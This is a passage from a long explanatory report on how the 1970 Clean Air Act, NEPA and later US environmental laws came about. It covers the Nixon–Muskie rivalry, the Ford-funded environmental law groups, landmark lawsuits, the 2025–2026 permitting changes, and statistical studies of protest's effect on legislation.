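Accounts of the lobbying also conflict. Billings remembered ten or eleven men making policy in a closed room without lobbyists, but the commission describes intense lobbying by both industry and environmental groups. Companies clearly met the senators. The most plausible way to reconcile these accounts comes from Layzer and Rinfret, who argue that business had not yet organised itself to lobby effectively on pollution. It did so later, largely in reaction to these laws.

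### The conference and the election

Robert Griffin, a Republican from the car-making state of Michigan, asked Muskie on the Senate floor whether his committee had held hearings on the 1975 deadline. Muskie admitted that it had not. He said the deadline was based on public health, and that if the companies could not meet it, they could come back to Congress. Griffin complained that the bill might demand the impossible, but even he did not vote against it.

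The White House disliked the Senate bill but was afraid to oppose it publicly. In September Whitaker wrote that doing so would make Nixon look "too soft on pollution" and wouldn't change the result. Russell Train, who chaired the new Council on Environmental Quality, urged Nixon to embrace the bill, partly because its basic ideas were the administration's own. Other aides wanted to slow it down. One wrote on 3 October that the administration would have more room to manoeuvre if Congress waited until after the midterm election, and that losing the bill altogether would hardly matter.

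Later events suggest that he understood the politics. According to Billings, the House members of the conference committee accepted the 1975 deadline just before the election on 3 November, but when they returned, none of them could quite remember agreeing to it. Meanwhile, HEW Secretary Elliot Richardson was pressing them to weaken the car deadline and drop citizen suits, as part of Whitaker's plan to change the bill without Nixon having to criticise it.

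The House side then offered to keep the 1975 deadline if car makers could get an unlimited number of extensions. The Senate's staff drew up four compromises, each giving the companies one more year than the Senate bill did. Several tired senators were ready to accept. Muskie refused, and when somebody warned him that this would kill the bill, he replied, "then let the bill die". The Senate conferees backed him 8–0, and even Randolph, who badly wanted the extra year, kept quiet.

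The House gave way, and the Senate's single one-year delay went into the final law. Nixon did not invite Muskie to the signing ceremony.

Billings worked for Muskie and is the main source for the scenes inside the conference, so he may have improved the dialogue in retelling it. But the White House memos independently confirm that Nixon's aides were trying to stall until after the election.

### The politicians' dilemma

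Elliott, Ackerman and Millian thought the law was stricter than either Nixon or Muskie wanted. They attributed this to a "politicians' dilemma", named after the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose that Nixon and Muskie would both prefer a moderate law. Each can back a moderate bill or a strict one, and the law will be strict if either of them backs the strict bill. Three things affect their scores:

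- A politician whose bill is stricter than his rival's gains 3 points from voters.
- A politician who looks soft beside his rival loses 2 points.
- Both lose 1 point if the law is strict, because neither wanted it.

Nixon's score comes first in each cell.

| | Muskie backs a moderate bill | Muskie backs a strict bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Nixon backs a moderate bill** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **Nixon backs a strict bill** | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

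If Muskie backs a moderate bill, Nixon scores 0 by doing the same and 2 by backing a strict one. If Muskie backs a strict bill, Nixon scores −3 by staying moderate and −1 by matching him. He does better with the strict bill either way. The same is true of Muskie, so both back strict bills and score −1, although they would both have scored 0 with moderate bills.

They could escape if they trusted each other to stay moderate, or if voters believed that a moderate bill was good enough. An established environmental group might have reassured voters by endorsing one. In Schroeder's summary, the three scholars argued that the groups of 1970 were too new to do this, and that their weakness made the law stricter.

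In practice, Nixon and Muskie took turns, and each could see the other's latest proposal and offer something slightly stricter. The political scientist Charles O. Jones, who wrote a book on the making of the act, compared the three bills provision by provision. The table converts his marks to numbers, with higher numbers for provisions that were stronger than those in the other bills.

| Provision | Nixon's bill | House bill | Senate bill |
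|---|---|---|---|
| National air quality standards | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| State plans for meeting them | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Emissions from factories and power plants | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Emissions from cars | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fuel standards | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Apart from fuel standards, where the House retreated, this is the pattern that bidding would produce.

The theory only partly fits Nixon. He made the first proposal in February but offered nothing stricter in answer to the Senate bill, which his aides spent the autumn quietly trying to weaken. His dilemma was whether to oppose the bill in public, and he decided that doing so would hurt him too much politically.

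It is also unclear whether Muskie got a stricter law than he wanted. His March bill suggests that he did, but in December he could have given the car makers an extra year with his own side's approval, and he refused. Perhaps he had come to believe in the deadline, or had promised it too publicly to retreat. The theory holds only if the second explanation is right, and the record doesn't show which one is.

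The rivalry also doesn't explain well why Eagleton and Baker did much to make the bill strict. Neither was running for president in 1972. Baker belonged to Nixon's party, so he can't have been trying to help Muskie beat the president.

### Jones and speculative augmentation

Jones was more struck by how far Congress had gone beyond what anyone knew how to do. He argued that legislators normally adjust an existing law a little at a time, considering what is technically possible and what the regulated companies will tolerate, and then look for a majority to pass the policy they have written. In 1970 a majority was ready to support strong action before anyone had proposed it, and Congress had to write a policy to satisfy that majority.

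Nobody knew exactly what this majority wanted, so legislators had to guess. They knew that a small improvement on the 1967 act would look weak, so each new bill had to be visibly tougher than the last. Jones called this "speculative augmentation". Legislators were speculating partly about engineering, but mainly about how much the public would demand.

Muskie's admission to Griffin that he had held no hearings on the deadline is good evidence for Jones. So is a poll that the Opinion Research Corporation took for the White House in May 1971, a few months after the signing. It found that 77 percent of people favoured closing factories that kept breaking pollution laws, and 45 percent would close polluting plants even if many of their neighbours lost their jobs. The senators had apparently read the public's mood correctly, though the questions were about lawbreaking factories and not about how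 soon cars should be cleaner.

Daniels and colleagues make the engineering look less speculative than Jones did. The subcommittee had years of industry testimony, leaked company documents and Baker's confidence. It also built in a one-year delay, and both Muskie and Eagleton expected the companies to return to Congress if they failed. An early deadline that Congress can relax later is a reasonable way to treat an industry suspected of stalling. Congress later postponed the car standards.

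Scholars still disagree about whether this was a good way to legislate. Manheim (2020), in *Transformation of Congressional Lawmaking by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*, accepts that the act is highly regarded but blames it for introducing a "command and control" model with unintended effects on American society. Ahlers, who stresses how much the act took from earlier laws, would dispute that it departed so sharply from them. But the deadlines and the refusal to consider cost in setting health standards were new.

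Jorling believed that the environmental movement would not have produced so strong a law without the widespread distrust of government that came with Vietnam and the riots. Members of Congress wanted to prove that Washington could still do something, and clean air looked like an achievable goal with progress they could measure.

### Rivalry without public concern, and concern without rivalry

The 1968 election suggests that the rivalry between Nixon and Muskie would have produced little environmental policy if voters had not cared about the issue. The two were already opponents, since Muskie was Hubert Humphrey's running mate. A book of Nixon's campaign positions contained 34 major policy statements, one of them on the environment. Humphrey mentioned the subject when he dedicated a park and a dam, and reporters asked Muskie about the war, inflation and crime. Nixon complained about dirty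 air and water in one October statement, but neither campaign tried to promise more than the other on the environment.

Many people already worried about local air pollution in 1968, but the issue still had little salience. In the payoff table, suppose voters care so little that the stricter politician gains only half a point and the softer one loses only half a point, while a strict law still takes 1 point from each of them. If Muskie stays moderate, Nixon now scores 0 by doing the same and −0.5 by backing a strict bill. The same is true for Muskie if Nixon stays moderate, so neither has a reason to move first.

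House members faced the same worried voters as senators. In June 1970 they passed a bill without the Senate's 1975 car deadline, and voters don't seem to have punished them for it. That suggests public concern was enough to get a national clean air law through Congress, but not enough to determine how strict it would be. However, the presidential race also influenced the House bill, which started from Nixon's proposals, and Nixon was partly trying to keep up with Muskie.

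Later laws show that Congress could be strict without a contest between Nixon and Muskie. Muskie's campaign had failed by the time Congress overrode Nixon's veto of the water law in October 1972, although his subcommittee had written the Senate bill while he was still a leading candidate. The Endangered Species Act, passed in 1973, a year after the election, was very strict, but it did not threaten an industry as large as car making.

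The conference of 1970 comes closest to separating the effect of public concern from Muskie's. House members gave in on the car deadline just before the November election, when public concern had the most influence on them. It had less influence after the election, and they tried to take the concession back. The presidential race was still on, and Muskie held out until they gave up. Without him, Congress would probably still have passed national air quality standards in 1970, but with a looser target for cars and many more ways for the companies to delay meeting it.

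## Environmental law groups and the courts

The Clean Air Act Amendments gave private citizens a right to sue polluters and the EPA. Few people can use such a right without a lawyer who will work for little or nothing, and in 1970 only a handful of organisations employed such lawyers. *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* (Sabin 2015) dates the founding of the main ones to between 1967 and 1971. Given those dates, the groups probably did little to bring about the laws, but their lawsuits did a great deal to settle what the laws meant in practice.

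### Who founded the groups

Scientists on Long Island founded the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) in 1967 with a local lawyer, Victor Yannacone, who had sued a county agency for spraying DDT on marshes. In an Earth Day speech at Michigan State University, Yannacone asked what people could do when the Army Corps of Engineers decided to flood the Grand Canyon. His answer was "sue the bastards", and most of the targets in his examples were public bodies.

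The lawyers Charles Halpern and Bruce Terris started the Center for Law and Social Policy in Washington in 1969. It took on environmental and consumer cases.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) formed from the merger of two groups. One was a group of New York lawyers who had been fighting a power plant that Consolidated Edison wanted to build at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson River. The other was a group of Yale law students, led by Gus Speth, who were planning an environmental version of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which had won the main school desegregation cases. According to SNAC's *Natural Resources Defense Council*, an archival biography, they merged "at the recommendation of the Ford Foundation". Sabin calls it a forced merger. John Adams, a New York lawyer, became the first director.

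The Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, which now uses the name Earthjustice, followed in 1971.

| Group | Founded | What Congress had done by then |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Defense Fund | 1967 | Was finishing the weak Air Quality Act |
| Center for Law and Social Policy | 1969 | Was working on NEPA |
| NRDC | 1 January 1970, by NRDC's own account | Had passed NEPA, which Nixon signed the same day |
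| Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund | 1971 | Had passed the Clean Air Act Amendments |

Some environmental lawsuits came before the environmental law groups. In 1965 a federal appeals court sent the Storm King licence back to the Federal Power Commission, in a case that Tarlock treats as the model for later environmental suits. The court let a citizens' group sue to protect scenery, although judges had usually required an economic or legal injury. It also held that the commission had to consider the scenery, even though the statute seemed at most to permit this.

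Lawsuits helped get around Olson's collective action problem. A campaign in Congress needs many supporters, each of whom can leave the work to others, but a lawsuit needs only one plaintiff whom a court will hear and somebody to pay the lawyer.

### The Ford Foundation's money and conditions

The Ford Foundation provided most of the funding for all four groups. Sabin found that Ford wanted to create an "antagonist of government" that would stay within the legal system, as quoted in a review of his article on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. Ford had reason to be careful. In February 1969, members of Congress questioned its president, McGeorge Bundy, about grants to former aides of Robert Kennedy. Two months later, Wilbur Mills, chair of the House's tax-writing committee, asked Bundy about Ford's plans to fund environmental law.

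Ford therefore made demands about who would run the groups:

- It brought in two prominent Republican lawyers from Wall Street, Whitney North Seymour Jr. and Stephen Duggan, as the Yale students' partners, according to EBSCO. Duggan became NRDC's chairman.
- It held back money from the Center for Law and Social Policy for more than a year, until the center had added establishment lawyers to its board. It also pressed Terris to give up either his job there or his post as chairman of the local Democratic committee. He left the center in 1970.
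- It set up a committee of eminent lawyers to review each group's board and its internal procedure for choosing cases.

Yannacone left EDF in 1969 and complained that it had forced him out to please Ford, but he and his colleagues also disagreed about much else. Notes from a Ford meeting that December describe him as a man who "could not be advised, guided or controlled". Marian Wright Edelman, who ran a law group for poor families, told the *Yale Law Journal* in 1970 that she wouldn't ask Ford for money because she didn't want its conditions.

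A 2026 conference paper, *Sue the Bastards?*, goes further and argues that Ford's grants turned EDF, over about a decade, from a confrontational group into a business-oriented one. Its evidence comes from grant files, which record what Ford asked for but are much weaker evidence of what EDF would have done with other funding. In any case, most of that decade came after the laws passed.

In 1970 NRDC, one of the most important of the law groups, nearly lost its Ford Foundation grant because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) refused it a tax exemption. IRS staff doubted that suing over the environment counted as charity, and their refusal delayed the grant. The House Republican leader, Gerald Ford, sent Nixon a telegram asking him to reverse the decision, and two other Republicans, Russell Train and William Ruckelshaus, publicly supported the law groups. The IRS gave way in November, about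 six weeks before Nixon signed the Clean Air Act Amendments.

The groups were also tiny, each with a few lawyers and few members. NRDC did not reach 50,000 members until 1985, according to Bridgespan, a consultancy that studies charities. NRDC now counts more than 3 million members and online activists and has about 700 specialists on its staff.

### What the dates rule out

The law groups did not cause NEPA. Only EDF was well established while Congress worked on the bill, and it was busy with DDT. The groups could have had some effect on the clean air bill, but the senators settled its main provisions between July and September 1970, when NRDC was waiting for its funding and the Sierra Club's fund did not exist. They could also have had some influence on the water law of 1972 and the Endangered Species Act, which came later. Even for those laws, as Schroeder points out, explaining how such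 groups organised is at best one step removed from explaining why Congress voted as it did.

Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, who described the politicians' dilemma, thought the groups' weakness helped their cause. Companies facing a strong environmental lobby can make a deal with it, because a lobby that must keep returning to Congress has reason to settle for part of what it wants. In 1970 nobody could make such a deal on behalf of environmentalists.

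In the last section's payoff example, a politician gained 3 points by looking stricter than his rival and lost 2 by looking softer. Suppose a trusted group's endorsement had convinced voters that a moderate bill was good enough, reducing both numbers to zero. Nixon and Muskie would each still have lost 1 point from a strict law, because neither wanted one, so both would have stayed with moderate bills.

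This theory assumes that a strong group would have endorsed a moderate bill. In 1970 the outside group with the most public trust was probably Ralph Nader's, and it used that trust to attack Muskie for being moderate. The water law also counts against the theory. When Congress passed it in October 1972, three of the four law groups had been at work for more than two years, yet it was at least as strict as the clean air law. The groups were still small then, so the case isn't decisive. The theory is most useful as a warning against assuming that a movement needs a well-funded Washington office before it can get a strict law.

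### Where the citizen suit came from

The law groups' most important tool, the citizen suit, came partly from Joseph Sax, a law professor at the University of Michigan. Sax thought that citizens should be able to go to court to protect air and water without waiting for an agency, and he drafted a Michigan statute to allow this, which passed in 1970. Senators Philip Hart of Michigan and George McGovern introduced a similar federal bill, and Gerald Ford introduced one in the House.

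The clean air clause was narrower than Sax's statute, which let judges decide for themselves whether a company was polluting unreasonably. Under the federal clause, judges could only enforce limits and duties that Congress or officials had already set. This suited Leon Billings and Thomas Jorling, the Senate staff members who had been changing "may" to "shall" throughout the bill, because "shall" creates a duty that a court can enforce.

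McEvoy (2013), in *Environmental Law and the Collapse of New Deal Constitutionalism*, argues that environmental lawyers built their field from legal tools that earlier reformers had developed for labour, welfare and discrimination cases. The citizen suit fits this argument, since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had already let workers sue employers for discrimination and let judges make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees.

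Suppose a state sends the EPA its plan for cleaner air, and the Administrator lets his four-month deadline pass without a decision. The clause works like this:

1. Any person may write to the Administrator and give notice of a lawsuit.
2. After 60 days, she may sue him in federal court for failing to carry out a duty that the act does not leave to his discretion.
3. The judge may order him to decide by a certain date, but not which way to decide.
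4. The judge may also order the government to pay her lawyers and expert witnesses. She gets no money for herself.

A citizen can sue a factory for breaking an emission limit in much the same way. Here the 60 days give officials time to act first, and if they have already taken the factory to court, the citizen can only join their case.

The provision on legal fees matters more than it seems to. NEPA has no citizen-suit clause, so groups that sued under it had to rely on the general law for challenging agency decisions. Lawyers for the groups that fought the Alaska oil pipeline under NEPA and an old leasing law spent more than 4,000 hours on the case. In 1975 the Supreme Court refused to make the pipeline company pay for any of that work because no statute provided for it.

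### Calvert Cliffs and the impact statement

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission was licensing a nuclear power plant at Calvert Cliffs, on the Maryland shore of Chesapeake Bay. The commission had written rules for complying with NEPA that kept the effect on its licensing to a minimum:

- The board that held the licensing hearing did not have to consider environmental issues unless somebody raised them.
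- Nobody could raise non-radioactive harm, such as hot water discharged into the bay, at any hearing announced before 4 March 1971, some 14 months after NEPA took effect.
- If another agency certified that a plant met its standards, for example on water quality, the board could not look into that subject itself.
- If a plant had got its construction permit before NEPA applied, the commission would not consider the environment until the plant was finished and needed an operating licence.

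A local committee, the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the rules. Their lawyer, Anthony Roisman, worked at a small private firm rather than one of the Ford-funded groups.

The court ruled for them on all four points in July 1971. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that a statement serves no purpose if it goes through the hearing in a folder and no one considers it. The commission had pointed to the requirement to follow the procedures "to the fullest extent possible". Wright relied on the House negotiators' explanation of that phrase and replied that it was not "an escape hatch for footdragging agencies". He also wrote that judges should enforce the procedure strictly but could overturn the resulting decision only if it was arbitrary or clearly gave the environment too little weight.

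The commission did not appeal. It rewrote its rules that September and reopened its reviews of dozens of reactors, and for more than a year it issued almost no new licences. Congress reversed one part of the ruling in 1972 with a water law that stopped licensing agencies from second-guessing water pollution limits. The Calvert Cliffs plant began producing power in 1975.

The opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant did not stop it, but they established that a court would hold up a project until an agency had done its environmental analysis properly. NEPA's drafters had expected budget examiners, not judges, to police the environmental impact statements. Without the Calvert Cliffs ruling or one like it, agencies could probably have treated the statements as forms to fill in.

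### Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus and clean places

The Clean Air Act required states to bring dirty air up to the national standards. It was unclear about places where the air was already cleaner than that, such as much of the rural Southwest. The EPA's rules allowed states to submit plans that let clean air get dirtier until it just met the standards.

The Sierra Club and several local groups sued Ruckelshaus under the new citizen-suit clause. They argued that he had a duty to reject state plans that let clean air deteriorate, because the act's first stated purpose was "to protect and enhance" the nation's air. On 30 May 1972, a day before the EPA was due to rule on the plans, Judge John Pratt agreed and ordered Ruckelshaus not to approve any plan that allowed significant deterioration of clean air. The appeals court upheld him without writing an opinion. The Supreme Court then split 4–4,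 which left the order in place without explanation.

A phrase in the statement of purposes thus led to a national programme. In 1974 the EPA issued rules that sorted clean areas into three classes and limited how much pollution could increase in each. In 1977 Congress wrote a stronger version into the statute, which required advanced pollution controls on large new plants.

Johnston uses this programme as his clearest example of old industrial states holding back their competitors. Those states may well have liked it by 1977. But it began with a conservation group's lawsuit and a judge's ruling, and members of Congress from Ohio and Pennsylvania had not asked for it in 1970.

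### The toxics decree

The 1972 water law required the EPA to list toxic pollutants within 90 days and then set limits on each. The agency listed nine in 1973. Two years later it still had no final limits for any, partly because it had to prove what level of each chemical was safe and then defend that level against the companies that discharged the chemical.

NRDC, EDF and other groups sued the EPA. The law left the agency no discretion about the deadlines, so it was likely to lose, and it settled in June 1976. Judge Thomas Flannery approved the settlement as a consent decree, which he could enforce like any other court order.

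The decree changed the EPA's method as well as its schedule. The agency agreed to cover 65 pollutants or families of pollutants in 21 industries, and to base most limits on the best technology available to each industry. Its engineers could then find out what the best-equipped plants in an industry achieved and require the rest to match it, instead of having to prove a safe level for every chemical.

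EPA staff turned the 65 entries into a list of 129 individual substances, which they called priority pollutants, and regulators still use a slightly shorter version. Congress wrote most of the decree's approach into the Clean Water Act in 1977. The judge repeatedly extended the deadlines, but the decree set the agenda of the EPA's water office for years.

Companies objected that a private group and an agency should not negotiate a national programme between themselves. The appeals court upheld the arrangement in 1983, by which time Congress had endorsed its substance. The objection still has some force, because a group with a few dozen employees had more say over what the EPA worked on than most members of Congress did. In a 1983 book on the courts and the Clean Air Act, the political scientist R. Shep Melnick criticised judges for continually adding to the agency's duties when it lacked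 the staff to carry them out, so that it dealt first with whoever sued first.

But Congress had set the toxics deadline and the EPA had missed it, so NRDC was asking for something that elected politicians had already promised.

### When lawsuits slow public projects

In *Public Citizens*, his 2021 book on Nader and his allies, Sabin argues that their attacks on government agencies helped undermine public confidence in government itself, which then helped conservatives who wanted less of it. The New Deal generation had relied on expert agencies to build dams, roads and power lines for the public good. The new lawyers thought those agencies served the industries they worked with, or simply wanted to keep building. The lawyers stopped highways, airports and power plants, delayed the Alaska pipeline for more than three years and defeated a Disney resort in the Sierra Nevada.

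Levine (2023), in *Beyond "Big Government"*, a review of the book, admires it but rejects part of its argument. Nader and his allies criticised agencies because they wanted them to regulate more, while Ronald Reagan wanted them to regulate less. Levine instead faults the movement for relying on courts. Once judges became less friendly in the 1970s and 1980s, the movement had no equally strong alternative.

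Sabin's criticism of the lawsuits, that they can stop good public projects as well as bad ones, seems stronger than the charge that the environmental law groups helped Reagan by damaging trust in government. Many other things damaged that trust between 1965 and 1980, including Vietnam and Watergate.

Levine's example is New York's plan to cut traffic and pay for trains by charging drivers to enter the busiest parts of Manhattan. In August 2021 the transit authority announced that the environmental review required by NEPA would take about 16 months. Drivers did not start paying until January 2025. The review explains only part of the delay, because Governor Kathy Hochul also suspended the plan in 2024.

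It is hard to say how common such cases are. The legal researchers John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated in 2020 that opponents sue over about one in 450 NEPA decisions. But most of those decisions are routine exemptions that people rarely challenge, and the rate for large projects with full impact statements is much higher. The threat of a suit also affects projects that never reach court, because officials write longer documents to protect themselves.

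Some people also defended the delays. Anthony Kline, who co-founded another Ford-funded firm, helped stop freeway projects in nine states in about 18 months, in part by enforcing rules that protected poor families from losing their homes. Anyone who thinks those freeways were a mistake would count stopping them as a benefit of delay. But NEPA imposes the same procedure on railways as on freeways.

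Congress could override the litigants when it cared enough. In July 1973 the Senate voted to shield the Alaska pipeline from further NEPA suits, with Vice President Spiro Agnew breaking a tie. That month the Senate also unanimously passed its version of the Endangered Species Act.

### NEPA in 2025 and 2026

The Supreme Court has read NEPA more narrowly than Judge Wright did. In a series of cases beginning in 1978, it held that the act requires agencies to follow a procedure but not to choose the greener option. In 2023 Congress limited most impact statements to 150 pages and two years.

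The biggest judicial change came in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. Several Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves railways had produced an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. Eagle County, Colorado, and environmental groups argued that the board should have covered more fully the effects of the extra drilling the line would encourage and of refining the oil on the Gulf Coast. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed.

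The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that an agency need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place from its own. He told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on how much detail a statement needs, and added that a flawed statement is not necessarily a reason to block a project. The act's aim, he wrote, was to "inform agency decisionmaking, not to paralyze it". The three liberal justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board had no power to reject the railway because of what would happen to the oil.

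Wright had also wanted judges to stay out of the final decision, but under *Seven County* they check the analysis less closely. For decades, lower courts had sent impact statements back for omissions, and an opponent can now seldom win that way.

Trump's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations at about the same time. The council had issued guidelines in 1970 and replaced them in 1978 with rules that bound every agency. The withdrawal took effect in April 2025, a few months after an appeals panel said the council had never had the authority to issue the rules. Each agency now follows its own procedures.

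Congress then changed the law. On 30 September 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which also covers reviews under the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Water Act (Jones 2026, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*). It passed the Senate 62–33 in November. The House approved it 249–176 on 1 December (Williams 2026, *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats*), and Trump signed it two days later (Portuondo 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*).

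The new act still requires impact statements but makes it harder to use them in court. Opponents of an energy project now have 150 days to sue instead of years, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). The bill also limited how long the lawsuits can last and how much a NEPA review has to cover (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). In return, Democrats got language that makes it harder for an administration to revoke permits, which they wanted because Trump's officials had been obstructing renewable energy projects.

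Many environmental groups fought the Senate permitting bill, and several tribal groups and the NAACP also opposed it. Sanders (2026), in *How the Senate permitting bill would weaken courts*, reported a warning that it would "close the courthouse doors" to the kind of NEPA suit people have used against pipelines, data centres and immigration detention sites.

They faced a coalition that would have been hard to imagine in 1970. Oil and gas companies and manufacturers lobbied for the bill alongside renewable energy developers, who had also been slowed down by the procedures. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, also supported it. Some Democrats wanted to wait and write a better bill when their party takes control of Congress in 2027, but other members of their coalition doubted that Trump would sign one.

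## Which cause political scientists credit most

Documents can show who wrote a clause, as they do for NEPA's impact statement, but not whether Congress would have acted if the public had been less worried. To learn that, researchers have to compare times or places where people were worried with others where they weren't. Sociologists have counted protests and environmental laws year by year over several decades. The political scientist Matt Grossmann tallied whom historians credit for each of hundreds of policies. Other scholars have compared the United States with countries that also wrote pollution laws around 1970.

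### Counting protests and laws

Advocates of protest like to cite "Amplifying Public Opinion", a 2007 article by the sociologist Jon Agnone. Agnone compared environmental protests reported in the *New York Times* from 1960 to 1998 with the environmental laws Congress passed over the same years. He also measured public opinion and "institutional" advocacy, such as lobbying and lawsuits. *Where does our power originate*, a Grist article by a campaigner who wanted more protest, summarised his results. Each protest raised the likelihood of a law passing by 1.2 percent. Public opinion had a smaller effect, which grew when there was also a lot of protest, and institutional advocacy had little effect.

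Agnone argues that most people say they favour protecting the environment, and that politicians agree but do nothing until protests make the issue salient. This fits the polls of the 1960s, in which concern about pollution rose several years before its salience did.

His estimates have changed, though. The University of Washington described an earlier version of the study, which covered 406 laws passed between 1960 and 1994. In that version, each protest raised the number of laws by 2.2 percent, and public opinion had little effect by itself. With an average of 12 laws a year, 20 protests would have added about five laws (44 percent) by the earlier estimate and three (24 percent) by the later one. In the earlier version, a bill was also 75 percent more likely to pass when Democrats controlled both chambers, and more than 200 percent more likely in an election year.

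Agnone also co-wrote a study that undercuts his own result. In *Movement organizations, synergistic tactics and environmental public policy*, Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2010) separated agenda setting, which means getting Congress to take up an issue, from passing laws. They measured agenda setting by the number of hearings. Their working paper, *Where and How Do Movements Matter*, gives the design and estimates in detail.

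For each year from 1961 to 1990 they counted the environmental hearings that Congress held, which averaged 67, and the environmental laws that it passed, which averaged 11. For the movement, they took 482 environmental events from a database of *New York Times* reports. They separated outsider tactics (marches, demonstrations, civil disobedience) from insider tactics (lawsuits, press conferences, distributing information). They also identified 608 national environmental organisations and worked out how many were active each year. For laws, the equation had this form:

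*ln(expected laws) = constant + a × protests + b × insider actions + c × organisations + h × hearings + controls*

The equation uses the movement's activities and the hearings from the year before the laws. The controls include public opinion, media coverage, air pollution, the party balance and whether it was an election year. Because the left side is a logarithm, each coefficient gives an approximate percentage change in the number of laws. An *h* of 0.018, for example, means that one more hearing went with about 1.8 percent more laws the next year. The table converts the estimates to percentages and uses "no clear effect" for those too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

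| Change in one year | Hearings the next year | Laws the next year | Laws the next year, among years with equal hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more protest | Up 5% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| One more insider action | Up 4% | Up 3% | No clear effect |
| Ten more organisations | Up 3% | Up 2% | No clear effect |
| Ten more hearings | | | Up 19% |

The movement may still have influenced laws, despite the result in the last column. Suppose protests lead a committee to hold hearings, and the hearings lead to a law. If a researcher compares only years with equal numbers of hearings, the protests will seem to have done nothing, because their whole effect came through the hearings. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the movement probably influenced laws in this indirect way. But the hearings may have caused little. Committees hold hearings on bills they already mean to pass, so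 a year with many hearings may only be a sign that laws are coming.

Protest also had the weakest link with hearings of the three. That link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the previous year's number of hearings, while the effect of organisations remained.

They did find one direct effect on laws, in years with a lot of both protest and insider activity. In the working paper's estimates, an extra lawsuit or press conference was associated with about 1 percent fewer laws in a year with no protests, about 1.5 percent more in an average year, with six protests, and about 7 percent more in the busiest year, with 17. The usual explanation is the "radical flank effect", in which officials make concessions to a movement's moderates to avoid dealing with its militants. The nearest thing to a radical flank in the making of the Clean Air Act was Ralph Nader's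 attack on Muskie, which a count of marches would not include.

*Cross-Cutting Influences of Environmental Protest and Legislation* (Olzak and Soule, 2009) covers the same 30 years. It found that protest had no direct effect on whether laws passed, while institutional activities raised the number of hearings. The Climate Emergency Fund, which backs climate protest, simplifies this in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), citing the study as evidence that more environmental protest led to more hearings. The wording is defensible, because Olzak and Soule treat institutional activity as one type of protest, but most readers will take "protest" to mean marches.

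Sarah Soule and her colleagues later studied what environmental groups do once a hearing begins, using every House hearing on species and forest protection from 1988 onwards. *It Takes More Than Mass Protests to Drive Change* (Waikar 2019) reports that the groups had more effect on legislation when their own experts testified. The groups first made legislators aware of what constituents cared about and then gave them detailed advice. Lynton Caldwell had given detailed advice on NEPA, though as the committee's own consultant.

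### Protest with allies in government

*Useless Protest* (Giugni 2007) tests whether protest works by itself, by first winning over politicians or the public, or only when both already support the cause. It covers the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements from 1975 to 1995. For the ecology movement, Giugni compared the number of protests in one year with the change in the EPA's share of federal spending the next. He used spending rather than laws passed because spending can be compared from year to year, while laws differ widely in how much they change policy.

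Protest alone had a standardised coefficient of 0.02, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. The coefficient rose to 0.48 when Giugni multiplied the number of protests by the number of public statements in which politicians supported the cause, and to 0.66 when he also multiplied by favourable public opinion. He found no sign that protest had won over the politicians or the public beforehand. He concluded that movements have at best a moderate effect, and only when they already have help.

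The joint coefficient of 0.48 may overstate what protest added. Politicians' statements on their own had a coefficient of 0.37, which was not statistically significant but is not far below 0.48. Giugni included the product of protest and statements without also including each separately, which he warns can bias the result. He also had only 16 to 20 yearly observations.

Still, the general idea fits the first Earth Day well, because a senator started it, local volunteers ran it, and the public already cared about pollution. But because all three factors were present, we can't tell from Earth Day how much each one contributed.

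Petrow suggests that studies like these often find no effect because they match one movement with one policy. He treated liberal movements as a group that rises and falls together, and found that they affected public opinion and the ideological direction of votes in Congress, especially when there were more Democrats. If he is right, the antiwar and civil rights movements may have helped the environmental laws along, and a study that counted only environmental protests would miss their effect. Thomas Jorling, the Republicans' lawyer on Muskie's subcommittee, thought something similar about Vietnam and the riots.

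### Why the yearly counts say little about 1970

Johnson and colleagues matched each year's laws with the previous year's protests, which alone makes their study nearly useless for judging Earth Day's effect. Their method pairs the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 with the protests of 1969, and Earth Day with the laws of 1971.

The newspaper data used by Johnson and colleagues also capture very little of Earth Day. The study records at most 17 protests and 24 insider actions in any year, although the first Earth Day alone had thousands of events. Quiet insider work is even harder to detect in newspapers. Johnson and colleagues warn that newspapers report protests more readily than institutional activity, and no reporter attended the closed sessions where Muskie's subcommittee wrote its clean air bill.

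Johnson and colleagues also gave every law equal weight. Their count averages 11 laws a year over thirty years, or about 330 in all, but they cite just over thirty major environmental laws in the 1970s. Most of the laws they counted must therefore have been minor, yet each has the same weight as NEPA. They also say that their research does not address what the laws contained. Olzak and Soule separated major laws from the rest and found that the level of air pollution and the party balance in Congress affected only the major ones, so whatever explains the average environmental law may not explain the four that matter here.

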